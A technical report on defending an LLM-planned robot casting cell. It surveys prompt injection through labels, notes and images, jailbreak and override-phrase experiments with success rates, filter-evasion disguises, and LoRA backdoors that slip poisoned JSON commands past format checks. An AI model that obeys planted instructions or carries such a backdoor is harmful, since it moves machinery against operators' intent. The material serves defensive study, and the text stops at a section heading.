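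*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a protected area of the processor and letting customers verify which software is running there. Its prototype blocked all four malicious-router attacks in the paper's tests. For a factory that uses one model from one provider, doing without a router is simpler. The cell's own model relay can restrict where encrypted traffic goes without decrypting it.

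A legitimate gateway can become dangerous if attackers compromise its software supply chain. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects to more than 100 model services. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used on its own software.

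The malicious code searched the computer for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to an internet address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the code ran as soon as a program loaded any part of the package. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed either version to replace every secret on the affected machine. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs.

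The incident complicates the advice to patch internet-facing computers within days. A relay that installed every update immediately could have installed the malicious version, but waiting a day would have avoided it. The factory can specify exact versions, as the container image does, and have staff hold each new release on the update server for a day or two. Staff can skip the wait when attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update fixes.

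### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Someone who can't read a message can still observe its size and timing. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (Tang, Barradas and colleagues, University of Waterloo, 2023) tested how much these reveal about what a Kinova robot arm is doing. The researchers connected the arm to its controlling computer by cable and encrypted the traffic with TLS. The arm performed each of four tasks 50 times, with varied paths and speeds: picking up and placing an object, pouring water, turning on a switch and pressing a key.

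Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four existing methods for identifying websites from encrypted traffic scored between 26.5% and 71.5%. The 97% that Olesen disputed came from the researchers' own method, which looked for the traffic patterns of individual commands such as closing the gripper.

Padding messages to multiples of 800 bytes to hide the patterns added about 700% to the traffic and still left the attack's accuracy at roughly 70%. A stronger defence sent extra packets to keep the traffic steady. It reduced the accuracy to 31%, but with a bandwidth overhead of 478 times. Tang and colleagues suspect that industrial arms may be easier to identify because they repeat the same programs.

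Olesen's company, Universal Robots, sells arms of the same general kind as the Kinova arm, which it does not make. Besides objecting to the study's design, he told Dodds that the method could not extract program code, waypoints or the shapes of parts, and that an attacker able to listen inside a well-configured factory network would have easier and more valuable things to do. He knows of no documented incident in which anyone used the method to learn about a factory's process.

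He is probably right about the cable between the edge server and the arm. The internet link is more exposed because outside companies carry the traffic, and an observer there could estimate production without recognising any movements. The casting cell sends two requests per casting, one for each choice, so 400 requests in a shift imply about 200 castings. The factory could hide this by sending dummy requests at the same rate during the 16 hours when the cell is idle. That would triple the number of requests it pays for, so most factories would sensibly accept the leak instead.

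### Defences, in order

The first defence is for the edge server and the model service to check each other's certificates. The edge server should refuse to connect to any service whose certificate fails the check, and engineers can test this before production by presenting a forged one. Where the provider supports it, the service should also require a certificate from the edge server, so that a stolen service key won't work from another computer. The private key for that certificate should be stored in a security chip that doesn't allow copying, which would make a theft like the one from the Shark vacuum much harder.

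Instead of storing a permanent key in a settings file, the edge server can obtain a short-lived key that expires after an hour and permits requests to only one model. Malware that copies this key can use it for at most an hour, though malware that stays on the server can copy each new key. If the provider offers only permanent keys, staff should replace them on a schedule and after any suspected break-in.

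A fixed list of destinations limits the damage when either of these fails. The model relay in the DMZ connects only to the provider's named servers, so malware like that in the LiteLLM packages couldn't have sent stolen secrets to the lookalike address. The list would also block connections from an edge server if somebody had changed its service address. It is less useful against an intruder who opens an account with the same provider and sends the factory's data there, since the provider's servers are on the list.

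The edge server's settings need their own protection. Akingbola and colleagues recommend requiring a login token for every change, accepting connections only from the machine itself by default, and showing the operator each change as it happens. They also suggest a cryptographic check that detects altered settings files. The key for that check shouldn't be stored on the edge server, or an intruder could alter a file and recalculate the check to match.

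The last defence is to sign each command to the robot, which protects the part of the path that TLS to the model service doesn't cover. After the command checker accepts a command, the edge server signs it with a private key. A small computer called a verifier, wired directly to the robot controller's network port, checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who steals the public key can't use it to sign commands. The cell needs the verifier because many robot controllers can't check signatures themselves. The verifier also blocks the forged call from a laptop plugged in beside the arm, which the firewall couldn't stop. Programming traffic from the engineering workstation needs an exception, controlled by the key switch.

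### A replay attempt

The signed message also includes the cell's name, a sequence number and an expiry time to prevent replay, because an exact copy of a signed command would still have a valid signature.

Suppose an attacker has a device on the cell's network. At 10:00:00 the edge server sends command 101, to load the casting at pallet position 11 into the left-hand fixture. The command is valid until 10:00:10.

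1. The verifier finds a valid signature, the right cell, a number higher than the last one it accepted (100) and an expiry time still in the future. It passes the command to the robot controller and stores the number 101.
2. The attacker has copied the message and sends it again at 10:00:06. The signature is valid and the command has four seconds left, but 101 is no longer higher than the stored number. The verifier rejects it.
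3. The attacker changes the number in the copy to 102. The signature covers the number, so it no longer matches the message, and the verifier rejects this too.
4. The attacker tries delay instead. At 10:02:24 the edge server sends command 103, to load the casting at position 12, and the attacker holds it back. The edge server receives no confirmation and calls an operator, who loads the mill by hand.
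5. At 10:20 the attacker releases command 103, which would push a second casting into the full fixture. Its signature is valid and the verifier has never accepted that number, but the command expired at 10:02:34. The verifier rejects it.

Steps 2 and 5 show why the message needs both a number and an expiry time. The verifier has to keep the last number in permanent memory, or a restart would let it accept a recent command twice. It also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who set the clock back could make an old command valid again.

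The robot's status reports should be signed and numbered too. Nagaraja and colleagues include altered reports among the threats to this link. A false report that the arm had finished could lead the model to choose the next skill too early.

A signature proves that a command came from the edge server and that nobody has changed it since. An intruder who controls the edge server can have it sign any command, even if the private key never leaves its chip. The signature covers only the skill's name and parameters, so it remains valid even if somebody has rewritten the routine that the name refers to.

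Signing also does not help against the printed pallet label. The label misleads the model, but the reply still comes from the model, so the edge server signs the command, the verifier accepts it, and the arm carries a good casting to the inspection table.

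## Keeping hostile text and images from acting as instructions

The printed pallet label works without a forged message because a language model cannot reliably tell an instruction from a description. Ordinary software usually has a way to separate the two. An operating system, for example, recognises commands partly by a few special characters, so programmers can fix a flaw like the one in PolyScope 5 by neutralising those characters in any text from the network. A language model takes instructions in everyday language, which has no special characters to remove, and a request to put the castings aside looks the same whether a production engineer or a stranger wrote it.

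### One stream of text

When a request reaches the model service, the provider's software joins its parts, from the standing instructions to the customer's note, into one long sequence of tokens. It converts the photograph into numbers that the model processes alongside the words. Markers separate the parts. The model learns from training examples to give some parts more weight than others, but no separate software enforces this. Any part of the sequence, including the customer's note, can affect any word of the reply.

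*Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, by the security blogger veganmosfet, shows the complete text that one locally run model received. The model's rules, the descriptions of its tools, the user's question and the tools' output were all in a single document. The tools' output was inside blocks marked as the user's turn, so only an inner pair of tags distinguished it from the user's request.

Outsiders' content can enter the casting cell's requests through seven channels, some of which exist only if somebody sets them up.

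| Channel | Who can write to it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Work-order note | The customer, or an intruder in the customer's mailbox | In every request for that order |
| Supplier document | The foundry or a distributor | If engineers attach data sheets to orders |
| Part label | Anyone who handles the pallet before it arrives | In every photograph that shows the label |
| Rest of the camera image | Anyone who can leave a sheet of paper in view | In every photograph, unless the edge server crops it |
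| Machine alarm | An intruder on the PLC or robot controller | When the edge server reports the state of the cell |
| Tool reply | The owner of a website or database that the model consults | If somebody enables search in the provider's account |
| Stored memory | Whoever wrote the text that the edge server saved | In later requests, until somebody clears it |

Some of these channels are easy to close. Alarms come from a fixed set, so the edge server can send a code number and explain the codes in the standing instructions. The cell has little use for stored memory because each request already describes the current state, so the edge server can start every request with an empty history. Search can stay off. The note and the photograph are harder to give up, since they are much of the reason for using a language model.

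### From a printed label to a motor command

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, followed hostile text from the surface of an object to a robot's wheels. The robot was a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research machine, which Dorzhiev ran in a simulator with ROS 2. Its job was to read the text on an object and drive to the zone named there:

1. Text-recognition software extracts the words from a camera image.
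2. It publishes them on an internal channel as the object's label. Nothing on this channel checks who sent a message.
3. The robot's control program adds the label to a request, and the language model answers with the name of an action, such as moving to zone A.
4. Ordinary code converts the name into a speed and direction and sends them to the motors.

This experiment resembles the casting cell more than most robot experiments do. The model could only choose from a short list of permitted actions, and conventional software handled everything else, so an attacker had to get the model to choose the wrong permitted action rather than a forbidden one.

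Dorzhiev wrote three versions of the attack. The plain override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and go to zone B. The fake system message puts the request on a new line and presents it as coming from the system. The imitation markup surrounds the request with tags like those some models use to mark instructions. Each version ran 100 times on each of five models, and an attack counted as successful if the robot drove towards zone B instead of zone A.

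| Model | Parameters | Plain override | Fake system message | Imitation markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, about 13 billion active at once | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | About 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without hostile text, every model chose zone A every time. DeepSeek's 61% somewhat understates its weakness, because 15 of the 100 attack runs timed out and Dorzhiev counted them as failed attacks. Of the 85 runs that finished, 72% went to zone B.

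The attacks worked even when their wording was garbled. In a further test, a speech synthesiser spoke the attacks and speech-recognition software transcribed them. The software destroyed the imitation markup and got most of the words or their punctuation wrong, but DeepSeek still sent the robot to zone B in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run timed out. A defence that only strips out suspicious symbols would therefore leave the request in place.

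The test images were five computer-generated strips of text, not photographs of real labels. The text-recognition software read all five correctly, including a blurred one, but a creased label under shrink wrap would be harder to read. Dorzhiev also tested the models without the additional safety filters that a commercial provider might apply.

### Does a larger or newer model resist better?

Llama-3.3-70B obeyed every attack, while its much smaller relative ignored the plain override. Dorzhiev suspects that safety training taught the two resistant models to distrust typical override wording but not text that imitates the system. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also included only one model of each size, and the models differed in family, training and hosting as well. The results show that size alone gives no protection, but they don't show that larger models are generally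 worse.

Dorzhiev tested no Claude, GPT or Gemini model. Apart from DeepSeek's, the models date from 2024 and 2025, well before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a factory that buys one of the strongest cloud models can't use the table to estimate its risk.

A 2025 experiment tested two stronger models, but its measurements were much weaker. Veganmosfet connected a model agent to a mock SCADA system with a pump, a tank and an alarm. The agent had one tool for fetching web pages and others for reading and changing the pump's settings. When the user asked for a summary of a page containing invisible text, the agent fetched the page, and the text prompted it to make a second tool call that switched on the pump.

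All six models did this, even though the description of the tool for changing settings warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. The same hidden text worked on four open-weight models with between 4 billion and 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o needed different text, and GPT-5 took noticeably more effort, so the newer commercial models were harder to fool but still vulnerable.

veganmosfet reports no success rates, and does not count the failed attempts. The agent also had no step at which a person approved a change. The experiment therefore proves only that a patient attacker could fool each model at least once. The blogger's advice is to remove every tool that writes to the control system and to set that system to refuse such changes. For a model that only answers questions about a plant, this is excellent advice. In the casting cell it would reduce the planner to an adviser, because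 choosing a skill is already a way of changing something.

### Misleading signs and false readings

A picture can mislead a model about the scene as well as give it orders. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that make a robot's model give the answer an attacker wants. Their software searched for effective wording, then for the colours and other visual features that made it work best. The researchers tried the signs on GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open-weight model.

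The table gives the share of images for which the model produced the attacker's answer. The researchers did not use the images in the top three rows to design the signs.

| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on an unsafe roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Car makes the wrong manoeuvre | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
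| Drone follows the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Real robotic vehicle drives on, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real robotic vehicle drives on, sign beside it | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so part of its apparent weakness is ordinary error. GPT-4o made fewer ordinary errors but was easier to mislead with signs, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. Reading a sign more accurately can make a model follow it more reliably, which is another reason greater ability need not bring greater safety.

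In the tests with the real vehicle, a second vehicle blocked the way. GPT-4o's explanation included the obstacle and a possible collision, but treated the sign as evidence that driving on was safe. Better vision would not have helped, because the model had already identified the danger.

Wording mattered more than appearance. In the drone landing task with GPT-4o, carefully chosen colours with poor wording succeeded 6% of the time, good wording in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time, and good wording with chosen colours succeeded 73% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish and English also worked on the driving model, so a guard who reads only English might not notice one.

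The attackers in CHAI knew the robot's standing instructions and could test designs on the same model beforehand. A stranger would lack both advantages, but a former employee of the casting cell's integrator might have them. The cell's fixed camera and steady lighting also help an attacker, because a sign has to work from only one angle. However, the edge server can crop the photograph or cover the places where labels usually appear, which a drone looking for a roof can't do.

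Burbano and colleagues got a drone to follow the wrong car by putting the name of a police department on an ordinary car. The text gave no order, but it led the model to conclude that this was the police car it was looking for. A false rejection tag on a pallet in the casting cell would work the same way. The model would send the castings to the inspection table, the correct place for rejected castings, because the tag falsely marked them as rejected.

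Dorzhiev tested the same idea with numerical sensor data. The simulated robot's control program turned 360 readings from a laser distance sensor into a description of eight directions, each clear or close to an obstacle, and put this description in the model's standing instructions. An attacking program published false readings. An invented obstacle in front made DeepSeek turn the robot left, and obstacles on all sides made it stop the robot. It also stopped the robot when the way ahead was clear and the other seven directions appeared blocked. The attack succeeded in all 90 runs.

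The perfect score is weak evidence about language models in particular, since a conventional program that trusted the same readings would have stopped too. Dorzhiev concedes that an attacker with this access could have sent commands directly to the motors. Falsifying the sensor readings helps an attacker mainly by hiding the attack, because the log shows an obstacle and a sensible reaction to it. ROS 2's optional authentication would have kept the false readings out. The equivalent in the casting cell is a false signal that the mill door is open, which guarding against hostile wording would not prevent.

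### The robot's own user as the attacker

The best-known early attack on robots of this kind used requests made directly to the robot's model, rather than text or images in the robot's surroundings. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the robot's model accepts it. A second model scores the answers, and a third checks that the robot could run the code. The researchers tried it on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog, and often succeeded with every harmful task. According to Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, reaching 100% on all three took only days.

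Those robots used models that are now two or more generations old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that three recent Claude models resisted most automated jailbreaks, and that most of those that still worked adapted to the model's replies.

More importantly for a factory, the attacker in RoboPAIR is the person giving the robot its orders. That person requests actions the model is trained to refuse, so better training helps, and so does controlling who may use the robot. An outsider who plants a label has no conversation with the model and may ask for something acceptable. Moving a casting to the inspection table is one of the cell's 12 approved skills, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no reason to refuse that instruction when the only thing wrong with it is who wrote it.

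A robot's model can also refuse a harmful request in words but still produce the commands for it, as Huang and colleagues describe. An engineer who tests a planner should therefore look at the skill it selects and ignore any explanation it gives.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

The defence that needs the least extra computing is to label outsiders' text as untrusted. The edge server puts markers around the customer's note, and the standing instructions state that anything between the markers is information and never an order. Microsoft has a technique of this kind called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Labelling adds only a few words to each request and needs no second model.

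The markers are part of the same stream as everything else, so only its training leads the model to respect them. An attacker can also forge them. One of veganmosfet's web pages included a copy of the tag that ends a tool's reply, so that the text after it would seem to come from outside the reply. The edge server can make forgery harder by choosing a new random marker for every request and deleting any copy of it from the note. It can't put markers around words inside a photograph, but it can tell the model to treat all writing in the picture as information.

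A filter is meant to remove hostile text before it reaches the model. Dorzhiev built one with two stages. First, fixed rules check for suspicious words and patterns and block any text that names both zones. A small language model then evaluates any other text the rules flag, while unflagged text goes straight to the robot's model.

The filter stopped all the attacks it was designed for. Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each disguise 30 times. The robot obeyed in 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%), all of which used one of two disguises. Replacing a listed word with a synonym worked 30 times out of 30, and breaking up words with hyphens worked 28 times. The rules passed both disguises as clean, so the judging model never examined them. Three other disguises also got through the filter, but the robot's model didn't act on them.

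The 10.2% is an average over effective and ineffective disguises, and an attacker has no reason to use the ineffective ones. An attacker who could try all 19 would soon settle on the synonym and succeed every time.

The filter can also block harmless commands. It blocked none of the 20 tested, but each of those named only one zone. In the casting cell, a rule against naming two destinations would block an ordinary note asking the shop to inspect two castings and mill the rest. Loosening the rule would let more attacks through.

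Commercial filters use trained detectors instead of word lists, but they too can leave much of the risk in place. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

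### Training the model to resist

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions by including examples in the training data. This defence requires no work from the factory, and recent results are much better than those from the start of 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports tests by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions that had worked well against several models. The attacks were meant to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, in 37 scenarios. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of attempts.

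| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other companies, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but with Anthropic's general blocking filters. The choice of model clearly matters, perhaps more than any filter a factory could write itself.

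These figures still come from a fixed set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The rate was 4.8% in the September tests, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also changed the test conditions, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference. A factory shouldn't treat either number as a property of the model.

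Anthropic warns that fixed test sets can give a false sense of security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence they target, get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic therefore also uses an automated attacker that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. But it learns on earlier Claude models and then runs unchanged against the newest one, so it adapts less than a determined person would.

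Buyers can't easily compare how well providers' models resist prompt injection. When VentureBeat examined the safety documents for four model families, Anthropic's covered four kinds of use and showed how attack success increased with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score against known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

The September results for computer use, where the model works from pictures of a screen, are probably the most relevant to the casting cell. Fable 5.1's rate there was 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. A label could also appear in many requests. If a pallet holds 20 castings and the model makes two choices for each, that is 40 requests. At a success rate of 0.1% per request, and assuming the requests are independent, the label would succeed at least once on about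 4% of such pallets.

That estimate could be too high or too low. Forty nearly identical photographs will probably produce similar answers, so a label that fails once may keep failing. But the tests involved plainly harmful actions, whereas a request to move a casting looks harmless. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be caught, but this is less true in a factory where a misplaced casting looks like an ordinary mistake.

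### Separating reading from commanding

The Decoder reports that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved. In March 2026, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary, OpenAI advised designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage. One way to do this is to prevent the model that reads content from outsiders from issuing commands.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two models and ordinary software. One model receives only the trusted user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other extracts the values the program needs, such as an address, from untrusted material, but it can't use tools. The ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and applies fixed rules about where those values may go. A hostile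 email could still supply a wrong address, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

Microsoft's FIDES also relies on tracking where information came from. PYMNTS describes it as preventing indirect injection deterministically, meaning that it uses fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. The guarantee covers only what those rules cover, so if they allow an outsider's text to determine a value, the outsider can choose a bad one.

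Both designs suit tasks where somebody can specify the steps before anyone reads the untrusted material. They work less well for a planner that reacts to each new photograph, because what it sees is supposed to affect what it does next. The casting cell can still apply the principle by having one model, which cannot call skills, turn outsiders' content into a short form with fixed answers. A second model then chooses skills using the form, without ever receiving the original text.

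### One poisoned note in two designs

Suppose a customer orders 40 pump housings and wants two of them inspected before milling. An intruder in the customer's mailbox adds a paragraph to an email about the order. The paragraph is written like a notice from the factory's quality department, stating that the whole batch is suspect and every casting must go to the inspection table. The production planner copies the email into the work order without reading to the end.

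**One model reads the note and chooses the commands.** The edge server includes the note in every request, so the injected paragraph could take effect with any casting. If the model follows it, the model chooses the skill that moves a casting to the inspection table, and does the same with the next casting 72 seconds later. Signing the replies doesn't prevent this, because each one really does come from the model. The table has room for six castings and is full after about seven minutes. Reaching the alarm threshold of ten castings would take 12 minutes. By then, four castings would be lying on top of others, unless the command checker had a rule about the table's capacity.

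**A separate model reads the note.** When the order arrives, the edge server sends the note to a reading model that has no list of skills and no access to the photograph. It must return a form with two answers: how many castings to inspect before milling, from 0 to 3, and whether the note contains any other request. Ordinary software checks that the answers fit the form. The planning model then receives the form but never the note.

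The intruder's paragraph can still make the reading model give a wrong answer. If the answer is to inspect all 40 castings, the software rejects it and shows the note to a person. A person also looks at the note if the model reports another request. The worst answers that can get through unnoticed are three inspections, which makes the arm take one extra casting to the table, or none, which leaves two housings without the inspection the customer wanted.

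This protection depends mostly on how little the form allows. A form that accepted any number up to 40 would let the whole attack through. So would a form with a box for a written summary, because the reading model could copy the hostile paragraph into it. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance what a customer may change without human approval.

Handling notes this way adds few requests. With five orders in a shift, the cell makes five on top of its usual 400. The larger drawback is lost flexibility. A customer might reasonably ask for the castings with chalk marks to be milled last, but that can't be entered on the form, so somebody in the office has to deal with it before the order starts.

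Photographs are more expensive to separate, because the cell needs a new one for each choice, so a reading model would double the number of requests. That model could be limited to describing each of the 20 pallet positions as empty, upright, upside down or damaged. Text on a label could then no longer reach the planning model as an instruction, but it could still cause the reading model to report good castings as damaged, much as the false police marking misled the drone. A conventional vision program that recognises only the shape of a casting would ignore the writing, though it might miss unusual damage.

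When the note and the photograph both reach the planning model as short forms, it has little left to interpret. For many orders, a few dozen fixed rules could choose among the 12 skills instead, and the factory would need a language model only to fill in the forms.

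## Checking every command before the robot moves

A planning model that never reads the customer's note can still choose the wrong skill, either because somebody has misled it in another way or because it has made an ordinary mistake. The command checker is meant to stop both kinds of error by comparing each reply with fixed rules. It ignores the model's reasons, so a persuasive label doesn't affect it.

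The model's own refusals are a poor substitute for checking each command. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, on five unsafe tasks with a two-armed robot, and concluded that a model's refusals in chat do not carry over when it controls the robot.

### Seven tests in order

The checker runs the quick comparisons first, then the tests that need machine readings, a simulation or a person. It stops at the first test a reply fails.

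1. Format: the reply contains one skill name, its parameters and the number of the request it answers. The checker rejects anything else and never guesses what the model meant.
2. Permitted skill: the name matches one of the 12 exactly.
3. Parameter limits: the pallet position is a whole number from 1 to 20, and the fixture is left or right.
4. Machine state: the mill door, clamps, fixtures and gripper are in the condition that this skill requires.
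5. Work order: the order calls for this action, and the arm has not already done it often enough.
6. Simulated path: software moves a virtual arm through a model of the cell and measures how close it comes to any obstacle.
7. Human approval: an operator presses a button for the three rare skills, such as clearing a jammed casting.

Suppose the order for 40 pump housings is under way. The arm has loaded six castings and taken three to the inspection table, so pallet positions 1 to 9 are empty. The mill door is open, the left-hand fixture is empty, and the right-hand one still holds a finished part. The customer asked for two inspections, and the engineers allow one more per order if the camera shows damage. The table below traces three possible replies to the next request.

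| Test | Load position 10 into the left-hand fixture | Load position 10 into the right-hand fixture | Move position 10 to the inspection table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted skill | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Parameter limits | Pass: 10 is between 1 and 20 | Pass | Pass |
| Machine state | Pass: fixture empty, clamps and door open | **Reject: fixture full** | Pass: table holds 3 of a possible 6 |
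| Work order | Pass: seventh casting of 40 | | **Reject: fourth inspection, limit 3** |
| Simulated path | Pass: 35 mm clearance, 20 mm required | | |
| Human approval | Not needed | | |

A false rejection tag on the pallet might cause the language model to send the robot a command to move to the inspection table. The movement is physically harmless, so a check can catch the error only by comparing the command with the work order.

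The inspection limit also stops some correct choices. If 2% of castings are damaged, about one order in five will contain at least two damaged ones, and the checker will block the second. With five orders in a shift, that is roughly one interruption a day.

The response to a rejected reply should depend on which test it failed. If it fails on format, skill, limits or state, the edge server can treat it as a missing reply and follow the usual fallback. A reply that exceeds the inspection limit should go to an operator, because the casting at position 10 might really be cracked and the fixed program would mill it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a checker with the same three outcomes: authorise, reject, or defer to a person.

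### Why the wording of a command is not enough

A checker that reads only the command can't apply the machine-state test. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to set a machine's speed to 100 rpm. The instruction is acceptable when the light curtain, a sensor that detects anything crossing a set of light beams, is clear, but not when something is blocking the beams. The wording is the same in both cases, so a program that sees only the wording must either guess or get at least one case wrong.

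The researchers built 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and asked four small open-weight models to allow or deny each command. A model earned a point for a pair only if it got both answers right. Given only the command, one model allowed everything and another denied everything, so both scored zero. Adding the safety rules hardly helped. When the researchers also supplied the machine's state, the models scored 13, 11, 4 and 0 out of 15.

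An ordinary program applying the rules scored 15. Because the same rules defined the correct answers, this score shows that the program had enough information, but not whether the rules would keep a real machine safe. All four models had the same rules and readings and did worse than the program.

Taukoor and colleagues also tried two commercial-style content filters, which look for harmful wording. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on machine state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands. These filters have little to detect in a request for 100 rpm because its wording doesn't sound dangerous.

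All the state readings in the experiment were complete and current, but in a real cell the mill door could close in the second between the check and the movement. The loading routine should read the state from the PLC again just before the gripper enters the mill, and the PLC should hold the door open until the arm is out. Repeating the check also helps if an intruder takes over the edge server and skips the command checker, because the PLC still enforces the conditions that prevent a collision.

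### Holding the model to the work order

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) examines actions that are safe but unauthorised. In its example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to station 101 when its camera captures a notice redirecting deliveries to station 103. The new route is free of obstacles, so it passes a safety check.

Their defence starts with an operator approving and signing a structured description of the job, including the permitted objects, places, actions and limits. The system then uses fixed rules to check every action against this description. Like CaMeL, it also tracks where each value came from, so text from a camera can be used to describe the surroundings but not to change the destination.

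In 240 attack trials, two planning models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, followed the injected change 109 times. The rules rejected all 109 actions, but the test was easier than that score suggests because each attack broke a limit that the signed description contained. Chepuri and Srivastava also tested only plans and had not yet connected the system to a robot or a simulator. The principle still suits the casting cell, where the MES already holds the part number, quantity and milling program in separate fields. The checker can use the photograph to judge whether a casting looks damaged, but nothing in the photograph can raise the number of inspections.

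The work-order test fails if the order is false. Someone with a stolen MES password could enter an order to inspect all 40 castings, and the checker would enforce it.

### Trying the path before the arm does

The best evidence for simulating a path before the robot moves comes from a real robot arm. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 direct an arm that poured water, coffee beans and other materials between containers. Claude could name objects and set a few limited values, but it never specified positions or joint angles. Software checked the format of each request, then whether its values were in range, then whether the named object was on the table. The software then planned a path and simulated the whole movement in a model of the scene. The arm moved only if the simulation showed no collision.

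The system completed 29 of 40 pouring trials. When the researchers switched off automatic retries, it completed only 10 of 40, because many planning failures disappeared on a second attempt. This supports allowing the casting cell's model one more try after a rejection.

In the casting cell, engineers can simulate all 40 possible "load casting" calls in advance and store the results. Simulating a call again is worthwhile mainly when something in the cell has moved, such as castings on the inspection table that now block the arm's path.

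### A backdoor in the command format

The format test matters for reliability but is weak against a deliberate attack. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, showed this by training backdoors into four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without altering its original parameters. Developers share such files online, so an integrator could unknowingly install a poisoned one.

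The training data for each adapter had about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, an ordinary phrase in the user's instruction led to a left turn, whatever the user had asked for.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis compared two ways of poisoning the examples a model learned from. In the first, the model learned to write the wrong movement in plain words. The robot's software then prompted the model to convert the instruction into JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. The model usually produced the command that the user had requested, so the robot moved correctly. In the second, the poisoned examples contained the JSON command itself. The robot's software passed this command straight to the motors, so no later step could undo the change.

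Poisoning the JSON command worked in about 83% of attempts that included the trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the models still chose correctly more than 93% of the time, and the robot responded in under a second. The poisoned commands were valid JSON with ordinary speeds, so they would have passed checks on format, permitted actions and parameter limits.

As a defence, the researchers had a second model, Llama-3-8B, compare the user's instruction with the proposed command. The attack success rate fell to about 20%, but the time from instruction to movement rose to 8 or 9 seconds.

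These results come from a simulator and a small wheeled robot. More than a third of the training examples were poisoned, probably a much larger share than an attacker could slip into someone else's data. The backdoor may also be less stealthy than it sounds. The unpoisoned system was almost always right, but at 93% accuracy the poisoned one would make 28 wrong choices in the casting cell's shift of 400. Engineers who replayed a month of recorded requests before installing the model would probably notice the drop in accuracy, even if none of the requests contained the trigger.

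The danger from a backdoor is greatest for a factory that downloads a model or an adapter to run on site. With a cloud model, the attacker would have to tamper with the provider's training. In both cases, the state and work-order tests handle a backdoored choice like any other wrong choice, so engineers can limit what the backdoor can do without finding its trigger.

### RoboGuard and its two stages

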